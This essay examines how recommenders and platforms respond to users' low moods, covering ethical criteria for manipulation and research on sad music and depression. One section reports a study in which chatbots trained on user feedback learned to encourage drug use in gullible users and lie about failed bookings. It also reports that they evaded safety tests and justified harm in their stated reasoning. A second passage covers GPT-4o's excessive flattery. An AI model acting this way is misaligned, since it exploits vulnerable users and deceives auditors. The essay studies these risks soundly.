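In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook staff in Australia had prepared for an advertiser. The document reportedly described how Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when young people, some only 14, felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook called the premise of the article misleading. It said it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous and aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research hadn't gone through the company's usual review.

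Facebook thus confirmed that its staff had analysed young people's emotions and shared the results with an advertiser. The reporting didn't settle the dispute over whether any teenager was shown an advertisement because she was unhappy.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and passed the information to advertisers. In her example, a girl deletes a selfie, and a beauty company takes this as a good moment to sell her something. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that her testimony was "divorced from reality" and full of false claims. Her account fits the subject of the 2017 document, but it remains an allegation. Confirming or refuting it would require records of which advertisements the company showed, to whom and on what grounds.

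The best figures come from an internal Meta study that Reuters reported on in October 2025. Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined a sample of what the app had shown them over three months. Content the researchers called "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that dwelt on particular body parts or judged body types, made up 10.5% of the sample for the 223 teenagers who often felt bad and 3.3% for the others. Meta replied that the study showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products.

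The vulnerable teenagers saw about three times as much of this content, but Meta's researchers said they could not establish the direction of cause. The posts may have made the teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have searched for such posts or followed accounts that published them. Or they may have lingered on the posts without wanting more, and the app may have responded by showing them more. In the causal graph, searching belongs to the path through the stated want and lingering to the path through behavioural signals, and the study doesn't separate the two. Feeling bad about one's body month after month also lasts longer than a mood.

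Anneke Buffone, who was a researcher at Meta for almost seven years, thinks that platforms misread this kind of attention. In *Der Algorithmus zieht dich digital aus* (2026), an interview with the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, she compares it to driving past a car accident. Most people look because they notice danger, but a system that counts looking as interest would classify them as wanting to see more accidents. Her opinion is informed, but it doesn't measure how often platforms make this mistake.

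### Software that learns whom to exploit

A system can treat vulnerable users differently even if no one has identified them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with language-model chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. The chatbot answered a simulated user, played by another language model, which gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rated well, and the researchers repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot.

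In one setting, users told the chatbot about something harmful they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues first made every user "gameable", meaning that the user rewarded answers supporting the temptation. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence.

They then made only some of the users gameable, and gave these users a short background description implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in that group while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It gets the highest ratings this way because the two groups rate different answers highly. The same thing happened when the descriptions differed in other ways and didn't mention gullibility.

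A recommender could learn the same distinction from behavioural signals, such as the late-night browsing in the example app. Williams and colleagues note that recommenders already learn from user responses in a similar way, through repeated deployment and retraining or through simulated users.

The targeted behaviour was hard to detect. With 2% of users gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests lacked the cues that triggered the harmful answers. When Williams and colleagues had one of the chatbots write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user, which would reassure an auditor who relied on such explanations.

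The manipulation was also hard to prevent. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a tool that failed. Ordinary training had taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter in place, it stopped lying, but it still had an incentive to manipulate users and began to talk them out of the trip in less obvious ways, such as raising doubts about the weather.

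All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. The experiments therefore show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. The susceptibility was also a fixed character trait, whereas a mood changes. A system that learns from changing signals would have a harder task, since it would have to treat the same person as susceptible one day and not the next. Similar training produced harmful behaviour in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

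In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI later said that the model had also fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. The causes it named included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode supports the claim that training on users' approval can work against their interests. But OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not one confined to susceptible people, so the episode isn't evidence of targeting.

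People in a low mood don't always respond more to recommendations, which affects what a recommender would learn about low moods. Shi and Marini (2016), in *Can e-Commerce Recommender Systems be More Popular with Online Shoppers*, built a tool that classified online shoppers as stressed or relaxed without interrupting them, then studied their reactions to recommended products. Stressed shoppers were less receptive to the recommendations and used them less than relaxed shoppers did. Stress may work differently from sadness, though, and a stressed shopper who ignores recommendations might still overpay for something he found on his own.

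Shi and Marini suggest using mood recognition to find the "right time" to approach shoppers. Given their results, a system trained on clicks would learn to wait until shoppers were relaxed. If sad shoppers pay more, as they did for the water bottle, a system trained on revenue would learn to approach them when they were sad.

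## Criteria for acceptable and exploitative responses to mood

Judging which responses to a low mood are acceptable requires criteria as well as evidence about the mood's effects. Economists and philosophers have proposed several criteria, mostly for other purposes. Two offers to the man in the example app will help us compare them. On one low evening, the app plays him calmer music than usual. On another, it shows him a $500 loan at half past eleven, because people who browse the way he is browsing often accept. He had ignored the same loan at lunchtime. He asked for neither, so in both cases the app is relying on his behavioural signals.

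### Approval once the mood has passed

One criterion is later endorsement, under which a response to mood is acceptable if the user still approves of his choice after the mood has passed. It resembles a standard that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein set for "nudges", such as reminders and default options, which steer people without removing any option. They wrote that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

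*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes easy cases in which people already want what the nudge helps them do. Luke has heart disease and keeps forgetting his pills, so he is glad when his doctor texts to remind him. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't, until the pictures on cigarette packets put him off. Sunstein thinks cases like Ted's are common and that people recognise their own problems with self-control. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control issue.

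The calmer music probably passes, because the man is likely to be pleased with it the next day and would have approved if asked beforehand. The loan fails if he regrets it in the morning, and his lack of interest at lunchtime suggests he will.

Whether a user approves of an offer afterward can depend on when we ask. A man who accepts a $500 loan may be relieved to have the money the next morning and sorry when the first repayment is due. Approval can also depend on luck. A man who accepts a gambling bonus will probably approve of the offer if he wins but not if he loses, though the offer is the same. It would be better to ask users whether they are glad that the app made the offer than whether they are glad about how it turned out.

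A more serious objection is that the recommendation itself can produce the approval. Sunstein imagines a woman whose default health plan is cheap with limited cover, and who prefers it. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive plan with generous cover, and she prefers that one. She will judge herself better off with whichever plan she gets. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, and concedes that this kind of approval isn't entirely comforting. He keeps the criterion because it still rules out anything people dislike afterwards. To choose between options that people would approve of either way, he suggests studying people's welfare directly or looking at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

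Recommenders make suggestions every day, so they have many chances to shape what users approve of. Someone who sees a loan offer on every bad evening may come to see borrowing as a normal way to get through the week, and may sincerely approve of each loan. A company could test for this by showing loans to a random half of such users and a budgeting tool to the rest. If both groups were equally happy with what they got, the company could not use their approval to decide which one to show.

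*Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* argues that Thaler and Sunstein's standard relies on "purified" preferences, meaning what a person would want if his deliberation had no flaws, whereas behavioural economists have found that people construct their preferences when they face a choice. If so, the man's opinion the next morning is a second opinion formed in a different mood, rather than a discovery of what he wanted all along. It is still useful, but it can't settle whether the loan was good for him.

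### Mood as a reason and mood as an error

Economists usually treat people's choices as the best guide to what is good for them, but this works poorly when the same person chooses differently on different occasions. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule for such cases. Roughly, option x ranks above option y, written xP\*y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the rule ranks neither above the other unless there are grounds for discounting some of those choices.

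Whether two choices conflict depends on how we describe the options. Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but isn't relevant to evaluating the options. Examples include which option is the default and how a seller presents the alternatives. Hunger affects how much good a meal does, so they would include it in the description of the options rather than treat it as an ancillary condition. Each option would then specify what the person gets to eat in each state of hunger. They mention moods as another internal state of this kind.

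Someone who plays calm songs on evenings when he feels low and lively songs on other evenings is consistently following one plan. His mood is a reason for what he wants to hear that night.

The loan is different because he will spend most of the repayment period in other moods. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating conditions of experience from conditions of choice by imagining that someone else makes the decision. If a friend picked the music, the man would still be low while he listened. If a friend decided about the loan, the man's mood tonight would not affect the decision, and the repayments would be the same. By this test, his mood is part of the experience of the music but mostly an ancillary condition for the loan.

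Let x be taking the loan and y be refusing it. He chose y at lunch and chooses x tonight, so neither xP\*y nor yP\*x holds, and the rule doesn't yet settle whether the loan is bad for him. We could break the tie by going with what he usually chooses. Bernheim and Rangel are wary of this, because an unusual situation might be when he sees things most clearly. For example, a man who usually refuses loans when he is comfortable may have a good reason to accept one when his boiler breaks.

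They are more willing to discount a choice if the person misunderstood his options, for example because he attended to only a few of them, forgot something relevant or wrongly predicted the consequences. They call such a choice "suspect", and define a mistake as a suspect choice that his non-suspect choices contradict. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which nobody takes as evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

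A low mood can cause errors of this kind. If projection bias led the man to accept the loan, his choice tonight is excluded, leaving only his refusal at lunch, so yP\*x holds. But sadness alone isn't enough to discount the choice, since sad people can still understand a loan. Bernheim and Rangel would accept fairly simple evidence, such as a test showing that he had ignored critical information. The app could ask how much he will have repaid by the end of the loan and treat a badly wrong answer as a reason to stop.

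A user could decide in advance, with a setting such as "never show me loans after ten". The setting may be worth offering, but it doesn't prove that his daytime preference is the right one. He would choose it before the moment when he wants the money, and the disagreement is over whether people judge better in advance or in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that choices about choices can settle conflicts between what a person wants at different times.

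They also discuss people whose feelings and judgement are both abnormal, as in a paralysing anxiety attack. It would be wrong to give such a person whatever a calm person would choose, because a calm person doesn't need relief. They propose estimating what he would choose if he felt just as bad but could think clearly. This idea applies well to mood. A low but clear-headed man would probably still want the calm music, and might well refuse the loan. But nobody can observe this hypothetical choice, so a model has to estimate it.

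The criterion also misses some cases that look exploitative. Suppose the app charges a sad user $18 for a candle that it sells to others for $12. He understands the price and the product, and buys it. Unless sadness has distorted what he expects the candle to do for him, his choice isn't suspect, and the criterion gives us no clear reason to object.

### Hidden and indifferent influence

Theories of manipulation examine how a company influences a user, whether or not the user benefits. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) summarises a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle, who found three main proposals: influence that bypasses reason, pressure too mild to be coercion, and trickery. The first is too broad on its own for judging responses to mood, because few people choose a song by reasoning.

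Susser and colleagues' own definition of manipulation is closest to trickery. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They distinguish exploiting a weakness from correcting one, as a nutrition label does by helping people make a better-informed choice. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level exploits people's tendency to grab what they see, so it is plausibly manipulative even though the food is good for them. They add that a benefit can sometimes justify manipulation.

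This definition separates the two offers because the loan relies on a weakness in how the man decides, while the calm music just suits him. Both influences are hidden, since he doesn't know that the app chose either offer because of his late-night browsing.

The word "intentionally" is a problem, though, because the company could truthfully say that nobody planned to offer loans to unhappy people. Training alone can produce this kind of targeting, as it did with the chatbots that learned to give harmful advice to susceptible users. The defence is much weaker once the company has noticed the pattern and kept it because it increases loan sales.

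Covertness as a criterion is also open to dispute. If the app labelled the loan "for people who seem to be having a bad night", the influence would no longer be hidden, but the man would be just as low. Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that people often manipulate others openly. One of his examples is Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are appearing, but they still make her doubt her decision.

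Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's flattery stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. Susser and colleagues can answer that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed. Zaire's case is harder for them because the advertisements work even though she understands them.

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person reasons to do it. He applies this to notifications from the meditation app Headspace. The notifications are manipulative if the designers would have sent them just to increase use of the app, even if they gave users no reason to be mindful. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he preferred "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

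The loan offer is manipulative on this view, even with an honest label. The company chose half past eleven because loans sell then, and would have chosen it whether or not the offer helped the man see a reason to borrow. But the calm music is manipulative too if the company chose it only because it keeps people listening. Klenk accepts that his definition covers many ordinary sales and parents' handling of small children, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He also doubts that software can aim to show people reasons, which would make it hard for any automated recommendation to avoid being manipulative. His account may well explain what is unsettling about training on clicks, but we need another criterion to decide which of the resulting recommendations are objectionable.

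### Who gains from the mood

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer analyses exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which depends on how the two parties divide the benefits of a deal. He argues that this can happen even when both parties agree and both benefit. For example, suppose a driver's car breaks down in a snowstorm, and the owner of the only tow truck for miles charges him $2,000. The driver understands the offer and is better off accepting it than freezing, but the owner is still exploiting him. Wertheimer's benchmark for a fair price is roughly what the service would cost in a competitive market, where the seller couldn't profit from the driver's desperation.

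Suppose the candle is worth $25 to the sad man. If he buys it for $18, he still gains $7, but he would have gained $13 at the usual price of $12. The company has made the extra $6 from his sadness. Sad people's willingness to overpay for a water bottle suggests that charging sad customers more could work. The calm music, by contrast, gives him a better evening and the company a more satisfied subscriber, and neither gains at the other's expense.

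The market benchmark works less well for the loan. At a normal interest rate the price is fair, yet he may still have been better off without the loan. We can instead compare his position with what it would have been if the app had ignored his mood. He wouldn't have borrowed, so the company gains interest on money he would otherwise not have wanted. But we can count the interest as a loss to him only if we know the loan wasn't worth it, and that again depends on whether he endorses it later or understood it at the time.

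This criterion also does not rule out harm that benefits nobody. A forum run by volunteers might rank posts by number of replies and keep showing a user in a low mood arguments that make him feel worse, even though no one is taking advantage of him.

### Rejecting emotion recognition outright

On a stricter view, recommendations based on real-time emotion recognition are inherently manipulative. *From knowing too little to knowing too much* argues that software that recognises emotions can manipulate people, directly affecting their autonomy. A version of this view developed in European private law concentrates on commercial offers. If a company uses someone's emotional state to decide what to sell him, it aims for a moment when he is less likely to reflect. The loan is a particularly bad case because it is presented as relief from a worry and reaches him while he is trying to do something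 else.

Supporters of this view don't think disclosure solves the problem. "We recommend this meditation app because you are stressed" mentions the stress but not what the company hopes to gain from it. An honest message would add that stressed people are more likely to accept the price, and companies are unlikely to send that. Consent given at sign-up doesn't solve the problem either, since the user may have been calm when he agreed. The problem remains even if he is happy with his purchase, because autonomy includes making one's own decisions, even unwise ones.

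A flat ban would be simple to apply. A company wouldn't need to predict who will regret a loan, and an auditor could look for emotion-recognition software instead of trying to establish motives. But the example app contains no such software. A ban would affect the app only if it covered behavioural signals such as late-night browsing, and it would then no longer be simple to apply.

The main reply to the strict position is that it would condemn services people welcome. A listener might be grateful that an app detected his bad day and played something quieter, and someone in despair might need a crisis helpline he hasn't thought to look for. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* makes a broader case for recommenders. It acknowledges legitimate concerns about autonomy but argues that these systems can help people navigate an otherwise overwhelming range of options. That is a good reason to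 have recommenders but a weaker one for letting them read emotions, since they can help people choose without doing so.

The private-law version avoids much of this reply by exempting choices that commit the user to nothing, such as the next song or film on a service he already subscribes to. He can skip a song he dislikes. The exemption therefore allows the playlist, and the helpline isn't covered because it isn't a commercial offer. But the exemption is too generous to services that take people's time instead of their money. A video app could use a man's low mood to keep him watching until three in the morning without his ever agreeing to a contract.

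### Six cases

In each case in the table, a system has inferred a low mood from behavioural signals and chosen the item for that reason, without telling the user. The meal is at its usual price. The gambling bonus requires a deposit before midnight, and the higher price is for something other users can buy for less. In the last column, the ban applies only to binding commercial choices. Without that limit, it would rule out all six items.

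| Case | Later endorsement | Welfare economics | Hidden influence | Indifference | Unfair advantage | Limited ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm playlist | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on motive | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Familiar series | Depends on the next morning | Acceptable if he foresees the lost sleep | Acceptable unless it wears down his resolve to stop | Depends on motive | Usually acceptable | Acceptable |
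| Food delivery | Usually acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on whether it exploits tiredness | Depends on motive | Acceptable | Objectionable |
| Gambling bonus | Depends partly on luck | Objectionable if he misjudges the odds | Objectionable | Manipulative | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| Higher price | Depends on whether he finds out | No clear objection | Objectionable | Manipulative | Objectionable | Objectionable |
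| Crisis helpline | Usually acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on motive | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The criteria give largely the same result for the playlist, the helpline and the gambling bonus. The helpline is the most informative, because it responds to vulnerability more directly than anything else in the table. It is acceptable because it is meant to help with the problem and nobody profits from the person's distress. It may even be right to show it to someone who doesn't want it. A man in despair might dismiss the number tonight and be grateful for it a week later, whereas he may later regret accepting the loan.

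The criteria give different results for food delivery because it is both a comfort and a purchase. Someone too tired to cook will still be tired when the soup arrives, so his tiredness is a good reason to want it, and a normal price takes no unfair advantage of him. The limited ban still rules out suggesting the soup, because ordering creates a contract. He could still search for it himself, but less conveniently. Whether preventing late-night loans justifies that inconvenience depends on how often each kind of offer appears, and on how well a company could tell them apart without the ban.

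The example of the familiar series shows that these criteria are largely based on purchases. One episode is harmless, and the system may be suggesting exactly what the viewer wants. By the fifth, he may be too tired to enjoy it or to stop. He has spent nothing, there is no market price to use as a comparison, and the limited ban doesn't apply. Asking him the next day is the most direct way to find out whether the later episodes were a mistake.

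The criteria conflict most sharply when a company charges a buyer more because he is sad. He may understand the offer and, if he never learns what others paid, endorse the purchase for years. If we judge only by his satisfaction and understanding, we have little reason to object, because neither takes account of why the company charged him more. Later endorsement can take account of this if we ask whether he would still approve after learning how the company set the price, though few companies would have any reason to ask him.

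## When a sad person asks for sad content

In all six cases, the system picked the item. Suppose instead that the man in the example app feels low one evening and types "sad songs". If the app plays them, his mood affects the result only through what he asks for, and nobody is deceiving or overcharging him. But if an evening of sad songs keeps him low for longer, the app has harmed him by giving him what he asked for.

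### Why depressed people choose sad music

Most of the research on such choices concerns clinical depression, not a passing low mood. *Sad as a Matter of Evidence* (Arens and Stangier, 2020) compared 50 patients with depression at a clinic in Frankfurt with 50 people who had never had a mood disorder. Each person heard half-minute excerpts from six instrumental pieces and picked one to hear in full later. Two pieces were sad (including Barber's *Adagio for Strings*), two happy (including Offenbach's "Infernal Galop", the cancan tune) and two neutral. Among the patients, 51% chose a sad piece and 33% a happy one, compared with 32% and 50% of the controls.

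Participants then rated two possible reasons for their choice, that the music made them feel good and that it made them feel like themselves. Among those who had chosen a sad piece, patients leaned towards feeling like themselves and controls towards feeling good. Arens and Stangier explain this with self-verification theory, which holds that people seek experiences that confirm their view of themselves, even an unflattering one, because a stable self-image helps them make sense of their lives.

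The patients didn't want to be sad in general. On a seven-point scale of how much they wanted to feel various emotions in daily life, both groups rated happiness just over 4. Sadness averaged 1.4 among patients and 1.1 among controls. It would therefore be a mistake for a recommender to treat a patient's choice of music as evidence that he wanted to be sad.

The difference in choices is less certain than the paper suggests. With about fifty people in each group, a gap of 19 percentage points is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from almost zero to about 38 points. The paper reports that patients had 3.09 times the controls' odds of choosing sad music over happy music, but its own percentages imply about 2.4 times.

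Participants' sadness at the time did not significantly predict their choice of music (p = .095), though a study this small could easily miss a real effect. After allowing for current feelings, Arens and Stangier still found that patients were more likely to choose sad music (reported p = .035), but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .07 on the usual two-sided test. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly separate the effect of the disorder from the effect of mood at the time.

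Arens and Stangier took their music task from an experiment by Millgram and colleagues (2015), which also found that depressed people chose sad music more often. A later study by Yoon and colleagues found the same preference but a different reason for it. In answer to an open question, most of the depressed participants said that sad music calmed them. These participants were all female students with an average age of 20, and Arens and Stangier suggest that age or the form of the question might explain the difference. They also suggest that the music may have calmed the students by confirming their view of themselves, without the students realising it. This is possible, but the theory could then explain either answer.

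People can also feel calmer and sad at the same time. Heck, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active music making in fostering resilience*, surveyed 65 people with diagnosed depression who used music to cope with it. Of these, 58 said they typically felt calmer or more peaceful afterwards, and 14 said they felt sad. They could give several answers, so at least seven reported both. The question covered all kinds of music, but the results suggest that a sad song could help someone feel less agitated, even if they were no happier when it ended. An app that measured mood only from bad to good would miss this benefit.

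### Rumination with music

Sad music seems more likely to do harm when it feeds rumination, or going over the same negative thoughts again and again. In *Group Rumination*, Garrido, Eerola and McFerran (2017) surveyed 697 people recruited through websites about depression and mental health. They measured rumination with music by asking, for example, whether people could not stop listening to songs that made them think about the past. Higher scores went with more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.40) and with less improvement in mood after listening to self-chosen music when sad (−0.30).

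The survey also included the Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale, which measures how people use music rather than what they play. Five of its thirteen statements describe healthy uses, such as getting the energy to start the day's tasks, and eight describe unhealthy ones, such as getting stuck in bad memories. Unhealthy scores correlated with depression (0.47), while healthy scores showed almost no correlation (−0.03). The two scores were also nearly unrelated, so someone who uses music in healthy ways may also use it in unhealthy ones.

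Part of the correlation with depression may come from the wording of the scale. Depressed people often get stuck in bad memories, and might agree with a statement about doing this while listening to music even if the music had no effect on them. Participants also answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether ruminating with music leads to depression or the reverse.

Garrido and colleagues asked each participant to name a song they would play when sad, then counted the negative emotional words in its lyrics. The count had almost no relation to how the music affected people's moods (−0.05). Counting words is a crude measure of what a song is about, but the result suggests that an app couldn't identify harmful listening just by labelling songs as sad.

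Experiments on how sad music affects mood have had conflicting results. *Efficacy and Outcomes of a Music-Based Emotion Regulation Mobile App* (Hides, Dingle and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people's mood became more depressed after they listened to sad music of their own choice. In a partial replication, the experimenters first put people into a bad mood with a video, and sad music then made them feel better. This fits the idea that sad music helps someone who is already sad, although the experiments were too short to show what happens after weeks of listening.

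In *Music Use for Mood Regulation*, Stewart, Garrido and colleagues (2019) interviewed seven people aged 19 to 28, all with signs of severe depression. Six described choosing music that matched their mood. One said that it left her still sad, "but it's less heavy and it's like someone understands". Another used to listen for hours a day to songs about suicide, drug problems and self-hatred. She noticed that her mood was always low, began to suspect the music and stopped. But when the interviewer asked whether other music might help more, she defended depressing music, saying it had some benefits.

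A third interviewee insisted that intense music was helping her, even when her family said it wasn't. She changed her mind after friends with similar problems told her that such music had made them feel worse. Others recognised that certain music had harmed them but went back to it during later low periods. The interviewers raised the subject of harm if nobody else had, which may have prompted some of these doubts.

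These accounts are a problem for using later endorsement as a test. Someone who has been depressed for a month will still be depressed the next morning, and may approve of last night's songs for the same reasons he chose them.

### The loop between browsing and mood

The interviewees mostly chose their own songs, but on a social feed the platform chooses most of what people see. Hedrih (2026), in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*, reports that about one in three English secondary school students had seen self-harm content online in the past month. Most had never looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. The figures don't show whether unhappy students saw more of it than others, or whether they had lingered on similar posts before. The Instagram study doesn't answer the question about lingering either.

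If low mood leads people to negative content and that content lowers their mood further, the two effects form a loop. Christopher Kelly and Tali Sharot found evidence of both effects in studies of more than a thousand people, reported in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (2024). They used software to score the emotional tone of the web pages participants visited, and found that people who read more negative pages had worse moods and mental health. They then assigned some people to read negative pages and others neutral ones. The first group felt worse afterwards and, when free to browse, chose more negative pages.

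In a further experiment, search results carried labels showing whether a page was likely to improve people's mood, worsen it or leave it unchanged. People tended to choose the pages labelled as likely to improve their mood, and those who visited such pages felt better afterwards. The labels didn't remove or reorder any results. People's use of them suggests that many of their usual choices of negative pages weren't deliberate attempts to stay sad, although participants may pay more attention to such labels in a study than at home.

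Other experiments show that content can move mood in either direction, at least briefly. *Exposure to Depression Memes on Social Media Increases Depressive Mood* (Akil, Ujhelyi and Logemann, 2022) reports that effect in 32 healthy young adults. *Brief exposure to uplifting YouTube clips eases depressive feelings* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few minutes of hopeful videos about pursuing goals temporarily reduced feelings of depression and increased motivation.

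It is harder to show that a personalised feed adds to the loop. A pilot study by Carole Leung and colleagues, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in June 2026, examined the content of 60 psychology students' feeds. According to epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), a summary for doctors, each student watched videos from their own TikTok or Instagram account and trending videos that the platforms showed to new accounts with no viewing history. While they watched, scalp sensors measured activity in the left and right sides of the front of the brain. Relatively more activity on the right is associated with more negative emotional processing.

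About a fifth of the recommended videos were about friendships or romantic partners. Students with more symptoms of depression saw fewer positive videos about these relationships and more negative and neutral ones, even after the researchers accounted for sex and total screen time. Their brain responses were also more negative while they watched their own feeds, but not while they watched the trending videos. Across the whole group, though, brain responses to the two sets of videos were about the same, and students said they liked their own recommendations more.

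The study didn't measure changes over time, so it doesn't show that the feeds made anyone depressed. *Your Algorithm May Not Be Helping Your Mood*, an article on the wellness site mindbodygreen, suggests that people having a hard time engage more with content that feels familiar, and that the platform then shows them more of it. This is plausible, but the study's results could also arise if depressed students chose to follow different accounts.

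An example with invented numbers shows how much such a loop could matter. Suppose a low mood fades each hour to 60% of its previous depth, but the negative content it attracts adds back 20% of that depth. The mood then fades only to 80% each hour.

depth next hour = (0.6 + 0.2) × depth now

After five hours, 33% of the low mood remains, compared with 8% without the content. The man is never sadder than when he started, so he and the app might not detect any harm, but his low mood lasts much longer. His mood would get steadily worse only if the two numbers added up to more than 1. A feed that responds to each negative video with several more increases the second number. If sad music calms him, as Yoon's participants said it calmed them, the second number could be negative, and the music would shorten his low mood.

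### Ways to respond to the request

The app could play the sad songs. This respects the request, and the reports of calm and comfort suggest it may help. The app also has to decide what to play when those songs run out and what to show on the home screen tomorrow. Someone who asks for sad songs tonight may not want them all week, so the app can follow the request without treating it as a lasting preference.

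The app could also follow the request but limit repetition. The interviews give some support for this, since three of the seven people described listening to too much sad or suicidal music, and one said she eventually had to stay away from it. No trial in this literature shows whether a limit would help or how long it should be. Forty minutes of the same song might be rumination for one person and ordinary enthusiasm for another. Limiting what the app adds by itself would be easier to justify than limiting what the user may play. For example, autoplay could stop after an hour of sad music, and the user could restart it with one tap.

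The app could also start with music that matches the person's mood and shift gradually towards calmer or more positive music, an approach music therapists call the iso-principle. Stewart and colleagues cite studies in which this produced a more lasting improvement. One of their interviewees had discovered something similar, and chose music just slightly more cheerful than she felt. Switching abruptly from sad to cheerful music would probably fail for many listeners. Another of Stewart's interviewees said that music unlike her mood made it seem as if everyone else was having fun without her. Heck and colleagues mention an experiment in which people put in a sad mood tended to consider happy music inappropriate or ineffective for cheering themselves up.

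Hides and colleagues tested Music eScape, an app that lets users plan their own shift from one mood to another. It places the songs in a user's library on a map from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to energetic. Users draw a path from their current mood to the one they want and get a playlist of 15 to 60 minutes that follows it. The trial randomly assigned 169 distressed Australians aged 16 to 25 to get the app immediately or after a month.

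After a month, the group given the app immediately was doing no better than the group still waiting for it on measures of distress, well-being or ability to manage emotions. On a distress scale from 10 to 50, the average fell from 27.5 to 23.0 in the group with the app and from 28.3 to 24.2 in the group without it. Without the comparison group, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the app.

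But the result is weak evidence about gradual shifts, because most participants barely used the app. Twelve never downloaded it, another 34 never opened it and 31 had technical problems. The typical participant who downloaded it made two playlists. Users could also draw a path that kept them in a bad mood. And the trial measured distress over a month, so it could have missed an improvement that lasted one evening. A better test would randomly assign people who ask for sad music to a fixed sad playlist or one that shifts gradually, then measure how they feel that night and the next day.

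The last option is to offer help, either with listening habits or with the depression itself. Leung's team teaches frequent users of TikTok and Instagram to follow creators who post positive content and to reset a stale feed. Stewart and colleagues describe earlier work in which young people with depression were willing to reconsider their listening habits when the conversation was respectful and took their taste in music seriously. That would be hard to do in a pop-up message. Hides and colleagues note that only a third of young people with mental disorders seek help, which is a reason to make help easy to find, but they didn't test whether anyone would accept an offer of help inside a music app.

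### Paternalism and the risk of a longer low mood

Changing people's recommendations for their own good without their agreement is paternalistic. That objection is strong here because most people who want a sad song are probably not depressed. Suppose one listener in ten has depression, and depressed and non-depressed listeners choose sad music at the same rates as the patients and controls in Frankfurt. Of every 1,000 listeners, 51 would be depressed people choosing a sad song and 288 would be other people choosing one. About 15% of those who chose sad music would be depressed, compared with 10% of all listeners, so an app that treated every such choice as a warning sign would be wrong about most of them.

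Suggesting happier music could also do harm. Stewart and colleagues report that young people resent judgements about their music, which they often use to assert their independence. A listener who wanted to feel understood might take the suggestion as proof that nobody understood him. If he left for another service, the app could no longer help him.

But respecting his request doesn't justify everything a recommender might do with it. He asked for some sad songs, not for autoplay to continue until three in the morning or for tomorrow's feed to be full of breakups. Refusing to add these things takes away nothing he requested, so the charge of paternalism barely applies. That charge is also much weaker against an open offer, such as a button marked "gradually move to calmer music", than against a playlist that changes direction without his knowledge. Even if the hidden version worked equally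 well, he would still be wrong about what he was listening to and why he felt different.

The possible harm matters too. A sad album may at worst prolong a bad evening, and for many people it does the opposite. Self-harm content is much riskier, so showing a helpline instead is easier to defend, even though it overrides the person's request. The platform doesn't need to infer the person's mood, because the request itself is enough reason to respond.

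Repeated listening falls between these cases. The evidence that it harms people is too weak to justify a fixed limit for everyone, but some of the young people in the interviews had already set their own limits. They had trouble keeping to them because they sometimes lost sight of the harm when they became depressed again. An app could let a listener choose a limit during a better week and remind him of it in his own words when he reaches it. His earlier choice doesn't automatically override what he wants now, so he should be able to dismiss the reminder and keep listening.

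## Where the law draws the line

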